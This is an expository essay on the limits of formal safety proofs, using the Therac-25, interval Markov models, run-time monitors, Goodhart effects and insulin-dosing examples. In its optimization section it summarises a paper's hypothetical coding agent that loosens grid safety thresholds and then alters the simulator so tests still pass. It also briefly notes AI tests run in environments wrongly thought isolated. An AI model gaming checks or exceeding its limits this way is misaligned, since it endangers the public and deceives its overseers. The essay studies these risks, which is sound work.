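Zhang, Garlan and Kang introduced this kind of robustness in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (2020). They defined it as the largest set of unexpected action sequences from the environment under which a system still guarantees its property. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023), Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues defined it through added transitions instead and proved that every system has exactly one $\Delta$. Engineers can add a constraint to exclude deviations they know are physically impossible. To avoid checking every set of transitions, the researchers convert the calculation into a problem that existing algorithms for building controllers can solve.

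Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses that killed several patients. In the normal workflow, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. The machine must never fire an X-ray beam unless a component called the flattener is in place. Standard verification shows that the machine meets this requirement as long as nurses follow the workflow, so it would not have revealed the flaw.

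The robustness calculation shows that the Therac-25's safety property holds if the nurse presses enter or the up arrow repeatedly after choosing a mode, but can fail if the nurse chooses a mode and then chooses again. Meira-Góes and colleagues also compared the Therac-25 with the Therac-20. They count one system as at least as robust as another if every deviation that the second tolerates is part of one that the first tolerates. By that standard, the Therac-25 is strictly less robust than the Therac-20, and repairing the Therac-25's software bug makes the two equally robust.

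### Asking a language model for feasible deviations

Most mathematically possible deviations make no physical sense. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, give the example of a machine that outputs a part when none has arrived. Their small manufacturing cell, with one machine and a buffer that holds one part, has $2^{101}$ possible deviations. They therefore gave a language model the transition system, a description of each state and the relevant physical laws, and asked it to list the feasible deviations. An ordinary algorithm then checked every combination of the listed transitions.

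They tried two language models on three systems and inspected the lists by hand:

| System | Possible triples | GPT-5.2: listed (judged feasible) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: listed (judged feasible) | Feasible and on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cell | 108 | 18 (16) | 26 (14) | 13 |
| Therac-25 | 64 | 9 (6) | 21 (8) | 5 |
| Alternating-bit protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable channel | 2,048 | 16 (10) | 168 (60) | 5 |

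With the GPT-5.2 lists, the manufacturing cell tolerates 15 of the 18 transitions together. It fails if, for example, the buffer tries to unload a part and the part does not move, because the controller then lets in another part and the buffer overflows. The Therac-25 tolerates 7 of the 9, and choosing the mode again is still fatal. The protocol tolerates the lost, duplicated and corrupted messages that its designers built it to handle, much as Zhang and her colleagues had found in 2020. With Claude's longer lists, the checks of the manufacturing cell and the protocol had not finished after 24 hours. Even a list of 26 transitions has 67 million combinations.

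The algorithm's result is exact for the listed transitions, so its usefulness depends on whether the list is complete. For the protocol, neither model's list was complete. GPT-5.2's list omitted 55 of the 60 transitions on Claude's list that the researchers judged feasible, and Claude's omitted 5 of the 10 on GPT-5.2's. Shih and colleagues do not assess how well such lists approximate the truth, which they leave to later work. The shares they report, such as the 63% of GPT-5.2's protocol list that was feasible, measure what fraction of the listed deviations were real, not how many real ones were left out.

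### Proofs over a set of models

A *Markov decision process* models a probabilistic system by giving the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. An *interval* Markov decision process gives only a lower and an upper limit for each probability, and a *robust* one allows any specified set of probabilities. The verifier then computes the worst case over all the models allowed. Dalrymple and colleagues recommended this Knightian treatment of uncertainty for human behaviour.

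Suppose that in the insulin model one dose in 10,000 makes blood sugar fall fast, and that one fast fall in 100,000 becomes a severe low. The risk is one in a billion per dose, or one in a million over 1,000 doses. If the true value of each probability can be up to $c$ times as large, the worst case is $c^2$ times the original risk. The regulator's limit of one in a thousand is 1,000 times the original risk, so the proof succeeds up to a critical strength of about $c = 32$. Developers could find the critical strength of much larger models by widening the probability intervals until the verifier rejects the software, using existing tools such as the model checker PRISM, which handles interval models.

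Engineers usually estimate the intervals from data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds an interval model that contains the true process with probability at least $1-\delta$. A shield that blocks actions based on the worst case in that model is therefore safe in the true process with at least the same probability, though it may block more actions than necessary. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) gives a two-part guarantee for systems that perceive their surroundings imperfectly. With probability at least $\lambda$, the data yield a set of models that contains the true one. If they do, the system stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are guarantees for a single step. Even if $\beta\gamma$ is 0.999, this lower bound is only about 37% for 1,000 steps.

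Other guarantees cover only the next few actions. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the chance of a violation over that period under the worst-case model, but for speed it ignores the risk accumulated from earlier actions. The system can therefore reach a state where the limit no longer holds.

The figures $\delta$ and $\lambda$ account for chance variation in the sample, but not for a sample drawn from the wrong environment. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) points out that the data may not represent reality, especially if they come from a simulator.

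A larger set of models covers more possibilities but leaves less that anyone can prove, as Zhong and Zhu show with AI agents. A language model may propose different actions in the same situation, depending on what happened earlier. An engineer can simplify the analysis by listing, for each situation, every action the model could propose after any history. The list omits nothing, but it includes combinations that never occur. In their smallest example, with two histories and two proposals, this simplification leaves no situation provably safe, although some were provably safe in the detailed model.

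### When the truth lies outside the set

A proof over a set of models gives no guarantee if the true process is even slightly outside the set. The real risk may have barely changed, but the theorem does not show how quickly it grows with distance from the set. To estimate this, the developers have to repeat the calculation with a larger set or use a bound on the total error, as in the previous section.

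A controller that an algorithm builds from a specification can behave badly when the environment violates the specification's assumptions. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) describes specifications made up of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. The algorithm has to satisfy the guarantees only as long as the assumptions hold, so after a violation the controller may do anything. In the paper's example, a controller shares a communication channel between two devices, on the assumption that nobody locks the channel. If somebody locks it once, nothing in the specification stops the controller from admitting both devices at the same time.

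They repair the specification after such an event. An earlier method had deleted both the assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked channel. Replacing the assumption with a weaker one, that every lock eventually ends, lets the controller keep all four original guarantees. In five case studies, their method found repairs that preserved every guarantee. But a repair requires an observed violation, so it cannot protect against the first one.

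A wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies machines that must stay safe while they learn. Its uncertain model assigns a set of possible next states to each state and action, and is *well calibrated* if that set always contains the true next state. The machine may act only inside a *feasible zone*, a collection of state-action pairs in which every state is safe and every predicted next state also appears in the zone. If the model is well calibrated, the machine can never leave the zone.

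A model that fails this test can still keep the machine safe if it is pessimistic enough. Write $f(x,u)$ for the true next state after action $u$ in state $x$, and $Z$ for the feasible zone. By the definition of the zone, the machine stays safe if

$$f(x,u) \in \text{states}(Z) \quad\text{for every } (x,u) \in Z,$$

whether or not the model predicted $f(x,u)$. Suppose that the insulin model predicts a blood sugar of 75 to 95 mg/dL after a dose, that anything above 70 is safe, and that the true value turns out to be 110. The prediction was wrong, but the software allowed the dose because even 75 would have been safe, and 110 is safe too. A true value of 60 would have been a disaster.

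Pessimism also depends on the harm in question. A model that exaggerates the effect of insulin is pessimistic about low blood sugar and optimistic about high blood sugar. Nobody can check whether a model is pessimistic using the model alone, because the answer depends on what happens next in the real environment.

### Monitors that test the model at run time

The run-time monitor that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed as a backstop has to allow for chance, since unlikely events can happen even when the model is right. It also checks the model repeatedly, perhaps for years, and an ordinary statistical test repeated that often would eventually raise a false alarm.

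Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, solve both problems with an imaginary gambler who bets against the model. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it at every step. Each possible next state $x$ has a payoff $e(x)$ that multiplies the gambler's wealth if $x$ occurs. A bet is fair if its average payoff is at most 1 under every probability distribution in the set of models:

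$$\sum_x p(x)\,e(x) \le 1 \quad\text{for every } p \text{ in the set.}$$

If the truth is in the set, the gambler can't expect to gain. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. A monitor that raises the alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

For example, a robot moves along a line of cells. The model says an intended move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, and otherwise the robot slips the other way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. When the robot tries to move right, the gambler can place a bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. This bet is fair because, under the model, its average payoff is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15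 × 0.4 = 0.995. In the wind, the wealth tends to grow, and if the robot always moves right, the alarm comes after about 67 steps.

A real monitor doesn't know about the wind and has to learn which bets pay. For a robot that tries to move left nine times out of ten, the average delay depends heavily on the information that the monitor uses:

| Monitor | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|
| Ideal monitor that knows the wind in advance | 130 |
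| Uses the robot's position | 350 |
| Uses only how well each prediction scored | 1,200 |
| Learns about every transition separately | 2,100 |

When the robot moves left and right equally often, a monitor that relies on scores never detects the wind. The model assigns slips a probability of about 25%. In the wind, the robot slips on 5% of moves to the right and 45% of moves to the left, which averages 25%.

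Kurečka and colleagues tested the monitors on 925 cases in 23 environments. When the model was right, the false-alarm rate always stayed below 5%. In about 210,000 runs of up to 10,000 steps where the ideal monitor had found a mismatch, their new general-purpose monitor missed it 5.0% of the time, a score-based one 15.8%, and one that learned each transition separately 21.5%. So the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the model is right than an alarm is that it is wrong.

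Henzinger and colleagues designed the score-based approach to estimate how well a model predicts. Their monitor computes an interval that, with high probability, contains the model's average score at every moment. It can also compare two models. The researchers altered the probabilities in eight standard test systems by up to five percentage points and compared each altered model with the true system. In five systems, the monitor identified the altered model as worse after 70 to 105 steps on average. In the other three, the comparison was still inconclusive after 1,000 steps.

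The delay is much longer for one-in-a-million harms. Suppose the model limits the chance of a severe low to one in a billion per dose and the true chance is one in a million. A gambler who knew this would choose a payoff of 1,000 for a severe low and slightly less than 1 for every other outcome. The alarm would then almost always come with the first severe low, after a million doses on average. In practice, a monitor that watches only for the harm raises the alarm only after the harm has happened. To give a useful warning, it has to track something that happens earlier and more often, such as blood sugar falling faster than predicted.

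An outcome that every model in the set rules out is easier to detect, because the monitor can raise the alarm at once, provided it can observe that outcome. The insulin software receives blood sugar readings but no record of injections, so a second injection appears only as an unusually steep fall in blood sugar, which the model allows.

Transitions that the model treats as impossible also differ in how much they matter. In an example from Henzinger and colleagues, the system can enter a group of safe states that, according to the model, it never leaves. In the model, the probability of staying safe forever is 0.9. The real system has two transitions that the model lacks. One stays within the group and doesn't change this probability. The other leads out of the group and reduces the probability to 0, however rare the transition is, because the system has unlimited time to take it. Henzinger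 and colleagues therefore let the engineer give more weight to transitions that would invalidate the proof.

### Comparison with a sensitivity parameter

Like a sensitivity analysis, $\Delta$ shows an engineer what it would take to break a conclusion, and the engineer then has to judge whether that could happen. But $\Delta$ only distinguishes transitions that are present from those that are absent, and ignores how often they occur. Deviations in $\Delta$ are harmless however often they occur, while in the toy example a second injection breaks the property even if it happens once in a century. The probabilities $p$ and $h$ from the previous section are more informative here, because they show how frequent and how dangerous second injections would have to be to break the conclusion. $\Delta$ also can't always rank two systems, since each may survive a deviation that the other doesn't, whereas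 any two robustness values or E-values can be ordered.

The more serious difference is that Ding and VanderWeele's theorem covers a confounder that nobody has named, with any number of levels, while each of the 45 possible additions to the toy model joins two of the four named states through one of three named actions. None of these additions represents alcohol or a patient who has stopped checking.

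An engineer can still represent the *effect* of an unnamed cause, for instance with a transition from Active to Overdose when four hours pass. But that one transition represents every unnamed cause, and including it makes it impossible to prove that an overdose never happens. The result is the same whether an unnamed cause is negligible or common.

A harm does not appear in the analysis if the model has no state for it. The jammed pen counts as harmless in the toy model only because the model has no state for dangerously high blood sugar, which can kill a patient who goes without insulin for long enough. As Meira-Góes and colleagues define it, a deviation only adds transitions between existing states, and the transitions have no probabilities. Interval models include probabilities, but they also cover only the outcomes someone has listed.

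A small probability of error per step cannot account for every failure mode left out of the model, because an omitted failure mode has no known probability, as Zhong and Zhu warn about their own bound. For example, if the insulin software leaves every dose on the screen after the injection, the display could prompt a second injection every time, and nobody can estimate that risk without a model of how patients respond.

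They also warn against confusing worst-case proofs with observed failure rates. A worst-case proof is stronger evidence than a low observed failure rate if its conditions are correctly specified. If they are wrong, the proof no longer applies, but a trial with real patients can still reveal failures that nobody had thought of. Neither can replace the other, so developers who have both should report them separately.

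## Judging whether an unmodelled pathway of that strength exists

For the insulin software, a missing pathway breaks the safety claim only if $ph$ reaches about 0.001. Here $p$ is the chance that the pathway becomes active over 1,000 doses, and $h$ is the chance that it then causes a severe low. Whether such a pathway exists is a question about real patients, and the model cannot answer it. The argument that a higher critical strength is evidence of safety has four premises:

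1. The claim fails only if the missing pathways reach the critical strength.
2. People notice strong pathways sooner than weak ones, so few of the missing ones are strong.
3. A pathway's strength does not depend on how the system behaves.
4. If no single missing pathway is strong enough, all of them together are not strong enough either.

The first premise is a theorem, but the other three can be false.

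### Comparing missing hazards with modelled ones

Regression analysts judge a hidden confounder by comparing it with the variables they measured, and developers could judge a missing pathway by comparing it with the hazards in their world model. But the model includes only hazards that somebody thought of, so these may be a poor guide to the ones it leaves out.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes two cases in which a factor missing from the model outweighed everything in it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, when it is about 4.5 billion.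 He left out heating by radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. The bomb's designers at least knew that lithium-7 was there, but Kelvin could not have discovered radioactivity by comparing known sources of heat.

Developers can still find out what it would have cost them to forget something ordinary:

1. Remove one hazard, such as alcohol, from the world model.
2. Design and prove new dosing software for the reduced model.
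3. Run that software in the full model and compute the risk of a severe low.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Hazard removed | Patients who meet it in 1,000 doses | Chance of a severe low if the software ignores it | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 5% | 1% | 0.0005 |
| Alcohol | 30% | 0.5% | 0.0015 |
| Exercise | 60% | 1% | 0.006 |
| Late meals | 90% | 2% | 0.018 |

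Three of the four added risks are above 0.001, so the claim would have been false if the developers had forgotten alcohol, exercise or late meals. A missing hazard two thirds as strong as alcohol would be enough to make it false. Step 2 needs a new design because the finished software already gives cautious doses to people who have been drinking, so testing it would make alcohol look harmless. Hazards that contain much the same information have to be removed together, as McClean and colleagues advise for confounders.

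This benchmark requires a model with named variables. Wang and colleagues point out that some learned models, such as DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, predict only what they need to plan for the task, and that the facts retained in a compressed internal state may not be directly visible. Developers of such a model have no "alcohol" variable to remove, but they could instead delete the records of everyone who drank and retrain the model.

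The second premise is more plausible for some hazards than for others. Doctors have treated diabetes with insulin for a century, so a common and dangerous fact about patients' bodies would probably be known by now, and the table may well overstate what is still missing. They have much less experience with hazards that the software introduces, such as a screen that leaves a dose visible after the injection, so the table shows very little about those.

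### What people found after approval

Hazards discovered only after a model had passed review are a better sample. Formal verification has a small record of this kind. Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems*, examined three verified programs that keep data consistent across many computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs arose because assumptions that the verified parts relied on did not hold. By far the largest group involved the components around the verified program, with faults in interface code that is typically only a few hundred lines long. In more than eight months of searching, they found no bug in the verified protocols themselves.

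Wi-Fi is a similar case. When a device joins a protected network, a "four-way handshake" creates a fresh encryption key. The handshake had a security proof and had resisted attack for 14 years when Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This resets counters that must never repeat under the same key, and the earlier analysis had not covered what happens if they do. The 2017 blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* describes the flaw as fairly simple. Researchers later spent about twelve person-months on a model that includes it, and found no attacks in that model on the repaired protocol's main keys.

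These cases show that an approved model can lack something important for years, but they don't supply values of $p$ and $h$. The insulin developers would need reviews that count both the people exposed to a fault and the people it harmed. They could start with the recalls of earlier insulin pumps that the US Food and Drug Administration publishes, estimate $p$ and $h$ for each, and check whether their product reaches 0.001. Finding that two of fifty past faults reached 0.001 would be a much better basis for judgment than a list of modelled hazards, although the record would still lack faults that nobody has found yet. The record for AI systems is short, and several tests in 2026 ran in environments that the testers wrongly believed to be isolated.

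### When the system optimizes

The strength of a missing pathway can change if a system searches for the best action by a standard that ignores the pathway. Studying Fisher's hypothetical gene, by contrast, would not have made it more common.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only $J < L$ of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

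A second theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) gives conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. Any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. The paper's example is a system that recommends content and optimizes advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not diversity or community well-being. The person benefits at first, but eventually the losses exceed the gains. The reviewers liked the paper on balance, but one concern was how far its results apply to current real settings, according to the NeurIPS meta-review.

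The theorem concerns an omission from the robot's goals, but a safety proof can also omit a route to harm. The same mechanism operates if pursuing the system's goal makes the omitted route more dangerous. Suppose the insulin software is designed to lower average blood sugar, and the verifier lets it raise doses until the modelled risk reaches one in a million. Patients inject twice after one dose in 1,000. If one double dose in 10,000 causes a severe low when doses are cautious, the added risk over 1,000 doses is 0.0001, a tenth of the tolerated limit. If one in 100 does when doses are optimized, the added risk is 0.01, ten times the limit. The software isn't rewarded for second injections, but the higher doses remove the safety margin that had made them harmless.

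The effect is stronger when the system gains from the omission directly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Frequency before optimization | True quality | Score from a flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Someone who measured how often C appears before optimization would put its $p$ at 2%. A system that always picks the highest score gives answer C every time. Now let a penalty keep the system close to its original behaviour, so that the probability of each answer is proportional to its original frequency times $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$, where $\lambda$ measures how hard the system optimizes:

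| $\lambda$ | Share of answer C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.55 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate optimization improves the answers, but heavy optimization can ruin them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the true goal and the measured one takes extreme values. If such values are common enough, further optimization becomes useless or harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also finds that optimization can first help and then hurt, but that it stays useful when the goal is more likely than the gap to take extreme values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the gap are independent. In one of its cases, large gaps go with poor results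 on the goal, and maximizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum. To use these results, developers would have to know how often their world model makes extreme errors, which ordinary test data seldom show.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that competence creates the danger, because random or simple behaviour is safe under their conditions. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. A capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers can forbid any failure they have identified, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. If they are right, a weaker version's good record is little evidence that a stronger one is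 safe.

Their main theorem gives the least amount of information about the designers' wishes that an objective must contain for a perfect optimizer to be safe:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{v_0}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-v_0}\right].$$

Here $v$ is the score below which a result counts as catastrophic, $v_0$ is roughly the score from optimizing an objective unrelated to what the designers want, and $a$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. With $v$ = 0.5, $v_0$ = 0.01 and $a$ at one in a million, the minimum is only 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by assuming that describing one safe outcome takes terabytes and that designers need millions or billions of such outcomes as fallbacks. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information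 about the value of another. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would stay very large.

### The worst permitted action

The best reply to the optimization objection is to compute $h$ for the worst action that the system's rules permit, however unlikely that action is. Suppose that the insulin software can never recommend more than ten units, and that a second injection of ten units causes severe low blood sugar 1% of the time. The claim then holds as long as patients repeat fewer than one dose in 10,000, however hard the software optimizes. This limit is stricter than typical doses would require.

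The reply works here because the software has only one kind of action and a cap on its size. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, without a cap, a robot might gain a tiny amount on a mentioned attribute while destroying a huge amount of an unmentioned one, so the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately. An agent that can write code and send messages is closer to that robot. For many missing pathways, its worst permitted action would cause harm almost every time, and the claim would hold only if $p$ were below 0.001.

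Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the person gains if the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute constant, but they admit that this is difficult when the attributes are numerous and unknown. Another solution assumes that the robot never destroys resources needlessly. The person updates the robot's objective at regular intervals, and the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The developers of the insulin software could raise the maximum dose one unit at a time and check the patients' records before each increase.

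Developers could also cap how hard a system optimizes. If a rule stopped the system in the example from giving any answer more than 1.5 times as often as before, C could not exceed 3% of answers. Marklund and colleagues prove that some amount of optimization does better than none, even when the objective contains very little information. But their theorem does not establish how much is safe, and in the table quality starts to fall while C is still a minority of the answers.

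### Many weak pathways

The fourth premise fails because the risks of weak pathways add up. Suppose the model omits 200 independent pathways, each with a 1% chance of becoming active and then a 0.05% chance of causing a severe low. Together they add a risk of 0.001, which is enough to invalidate the claim. Pathways that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination, as the slow insulin and the early dose did in the transition example.

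The developers can treat all the missing pathways as one variable. Then $p$ is the chance that at least one becomes active, $h$ is the chance of a severe low if that happens, and the inequality remains valid. In the example, $p$ is 87% and the critical $h$ is about one in 900.

Combining all the omissions means that an expert can no longer consider particular pathways. Nearly every patient will at some point do something that the model lacks, so $p$ is close to 1 and the result depends almost entirely on $h$. The expert would have to judge whether the omissions together cause a severe low in more than about one patient in 900, which is hardly easier than guessing the total risk. A trial is then more useful than an opinion, though it covers only the patients, habits and software version that were in it.

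As a compromise, the developers could group the omissions by kind, for instance into patients' bodies, patients' behaviour and the device. They would repeat the deletion test with whole groups removed and give each group a share of the 0.001. An expert on patients' behaviour can reasonably judge whether everything missing from that group adds up to 0.0005.

### Reading the number as a certificate

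Even if the premises hold, a regulator or a journalist may take a large critical strength to mean that no such pathway exists, as readers of medical papers often do with E-values. Very small probabilities make this mistake easier. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, mentioned probabilities of disaster below $10^{-40}$. Physics is not that reliable, so the chance that the estimate is wrong is far larger than the estimated probability.

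Reporting rules would help. A regulator could require developers to:

- print the proven limit and the tolerated limit next to the critical strength;
- give the whole curve of $p$ and $h$, and not only the point where the two are equal;
- name the missing pathways that reviewers considered, with an estimate of $p$ and $h$ for each;
- publish the deletion test for every modelled hazard, so that nobody can show only the weak ones;
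- repeat the analysis whenever the doses or the screen change.

Advice alone may not be enough, since most papers in the E-value survey named no specific confounder that might remain. But a regulator can refuse an application that lacks the required information. The list of pathways is probably the most useful part of that information, because a doctor who reads it may notice one that is missing.

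### The probability that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues start from a different question. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated the chance of a catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Write $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for "the argument is sound". Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X\mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A).$$

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

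For the insulin proof, suppose the world model has a 0.1% chance of failing, and a 10% chance of a severe low if it does. The second term, the risk from model failure, is then 0.001 × 0.1 = $10^{-4}$, a hundred times the proven bound. The total risk is still below the regulator's limit of one in a thousand, but it would exceed that limit if the chance of model failure reached about 1%.

The formula gives an average, which can hide how the harm is distributed. If 100,000 people use the software, $10^{-4}$ means ten severe lows on average. But if that average comes from a 0.1% chance that a flawed model puts every user at 10% risk, there is a 99.9% chance of almost no severe lows and a 0.1% chance of about 10,000. A regulator may find a small chance of 10,000 cases much worse than ten scattered cases.

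Ord and colleagues divide $A$ into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model derived from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. Their evidence for how often each part fails is rough:

- Allowing for uneven scrutiny, one study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction.
- Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations, although lives depend on the arithmetic.
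- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

A machine-checked proof nearly eliminates calculation errors but does much less to prevent errors in the model. Consistent with this, the bugs found in verified distributed systems were outside the verified protocols. So the developers shouldn't infer a low $P(\neg A)$ from the quality of their proof.

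$P(X\mid\neg A)$ is the hardest number to supply. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests using the probability one would have assigned without the argument. If an election model gives one candidate a chance of 999,999,999 in a billion and the model is flawed, the estimate moves back towards 50%. If somebody misunderstands a lottery with a billion players, the chance that a particular player wins is still about one in a billion. For the insulin software, a natural starting point is the rate of severe lows among similar patients who don't use it. If 10% of those patients have a severe low over 1,000 doses, 10% is a sensible first guess, although faulty software could do worse than usual care.

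Finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always raise the estimated risk. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without disaster. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can exist only on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

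### Objections to guessing the probability

The Reflective Altruism blog post *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* criticizes arguments that assign a non-negligible probability to an implausible claim without much new evidence. The 0.1% for the insulin model is open to this criticism unless it comes from a record like the one for recalls. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough numbers. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and anyone deciding whether to launch must use imprecise and contested estimates. Having to decide is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't make 0.1% more accurate than 1%, and the result for the insulin claim depends on which figure is used.

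Ord and colleagues argue that their method would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reason that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in ten million.

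A more systematic way to assign probabilities is to spread them over many theories of the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses this approach to prove an upper bound on the chance of harm. Each theory's current probability is multiplied by the chance of harm it predicts, and the bound is the largest product divided by $\delta$ times the true theory's initial probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true chance of harm never exceeds this bound. If $\delta$ and that initial probability are both 1%, the division makes the product 10,000 times larger. If the true theory is not among those considered, its initial probability is zero and there is no bound. The chance that it is missing is another $P(\neg A)$, which has to be estimated outside the calculation.

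### Two uses of the same inequality

The insulin claim fails when $P(\neg A)$ times $P(X\mid\neg A)$ reaches about 0.001, which is the same condition as for $p$ and $h$. The meaning differs, because $p$ can be a share of patients, while $P(\neg A)$ is a degree of doubt about the whole model. The two methods also require different things from the people who use them:

| | Critical strength | Probability of a flawed argument |
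|---|---|---|
| Numbers needed | Proven and tolerated limits | Proven limit, chance of a flaw, chance of harm given a flaw |
| Result | A condition for failure | An estimate of the risk |
| When judgment enters | After the calculation | Before the calculation |
| Flaws covered | Missing pathways | Missing pathways, wrong theories and wrong calculations |

A critical strength is useful when developers and critics disagree, because both can accept the condition and argue about whether it holds. But a regulator choosing between two devices has to estimate the risk, which means supplying the probabilities somehow.

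Independent arguments reduce the doubt in a way that a stronger proof can't. If a trial would miss a dangerous flaw in the insulin model only 1% of the time, whatever the flaw, the second term falls from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$. A second proof that uses the same blood-sugar model would add much less, because it would omit the same pathways. For the LHC, physicists made three arguments, each covering some of the ways the others could fail. They argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would lose their electric charge too slowly to be a special danger, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see.

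Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a limit on risk when they judged the safety of the LHC. For illustration, they set the limit at 1,000 expected deaths and divided it by the 6.5 billion people then alive. The probability that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster given a flaw, then had to be below $1.5\times10^{-7}$. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were seriously flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, which is in effect a critical strength. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the then-current safety report should not be the final word.
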